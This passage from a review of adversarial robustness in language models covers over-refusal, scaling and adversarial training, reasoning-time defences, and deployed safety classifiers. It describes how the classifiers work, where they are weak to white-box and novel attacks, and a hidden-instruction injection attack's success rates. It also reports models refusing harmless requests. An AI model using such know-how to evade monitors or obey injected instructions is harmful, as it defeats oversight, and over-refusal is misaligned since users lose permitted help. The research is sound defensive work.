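*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces over-refusal to representations that fail to separate harmless but alarming requests from malicious ones. The overlap argument for images then applies, because later layers can hardly answer a harmless request and refuse a harmful one if the two have nearly the same representation. A better representation would help with such pairs, but some of the trade-off would remain because a toxicologist and a poisoner can send exactly the same sentence.

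### Size, training and thinking time

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the closest parallel to the image experiments in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks with definite labels, such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Their main attack added ten tokens to the text.

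Size alone was not a reliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam, however, one model was more vulnerable than another 50 times smaller. Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation.

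At every model size, attacks succeeded more often when attackers and defenders both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse, but no model they trained was large enough to show this. Robustness also depended on where the attacker added text. After training on attacks that added text at the end, larger models resisted text added just before the end fairly well, but no model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

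Accuracy on unmodified text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, whereas image networks usually lose several points. One likely reason is that the attacker only added text. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can reverse a faint pattern in a photograph, so a robust network has to stop using that pattern. Adding ten tokens to a film review leaves every original word in place, so the classifier can learn to ignore the added tokens and still use the whole review. Training against an attacker who could replace words might lower accuracy on unmodified text. Including unmodified text in the training data may also have helped.

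Reasoning for longer before answering is another possible defence for language models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rate of many attacks on two OpenAI models approached zero as reasoning increased, with no adversarial training for those tasks, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in smaller public models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it may supplement robust training more than replace it.

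### Defences in use

Developers now also rely on separate classifiers that monitor a conversation and block it if necessary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's Claude models, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a single linear layer applied to the model's activations as it generates text. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

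In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38% for an earlier system, but their version of that design flagged 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new system. At the rate for their previous version, testers would have found about two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is not enough to show that the new system is more robust.

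The testers could not compute gradients through the probe, so these results give little evidence of how it would perform against a white-box attacker. Other classifiers have done far worse on unfamiliar attacks. Young (2025) tested ten public classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best overall was 91.0% accurate on published prompts but 33.8% accurate on new ones. Attacks also succeed more often when attackers can retry. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, using hidden instructions in a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% within 200 tries. With safeguards, it still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 tries.

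These systems also refuse some harmless requests, and developers partly choose how many. Anthropic gave the classifiers for its Fable 5.1 model a wider safety margin because of the model's hacking ability, and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless requests. Moving a classifier's threshold to block fewer harmless requests always lets more harmful ones through, and vice versa. A better classifier can reduce both errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one retrained to block far fewer harmless biology requests while still generally catching harmful ones.

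### How far does the image evidence carry over?

The lessons about testing carry over best from image models to language models. Circuit breakers, like many image defences, looked much stronger in their first evaluation than in later ones, and robustness to familiar attacks poorly predicted robustness to new ones. Training against worst-case perturbations also helps both kinds of model, but too much of it makes them less useful.

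The loss of accuracy is less clear in language models than in image models. Language models mostly keep their knowledge but refuse to answer more often, which developers can partly correct with better examples of what to refuse. Earlier work cited by Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing embeddings during training made text classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. These results don't contradict the theorems about images, because those theorems concern attackers who can erase useful evidence from the input.

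Researchers have mostly not tested whether robustness depends on the representation in the same way in language models. Studies of latent training, circuit breakers and probes all show that defenses can usefully target a model's internal states. But none of these studies froze a robustly trained language model, trained an ordinary head on it for a new task and attacked the result, as researchers have done with image encoders. None of them reduced superposition in a language model to see whether jailbreaks became harder, either. Robust image encoders do protect vision-language models, but only against altered images.
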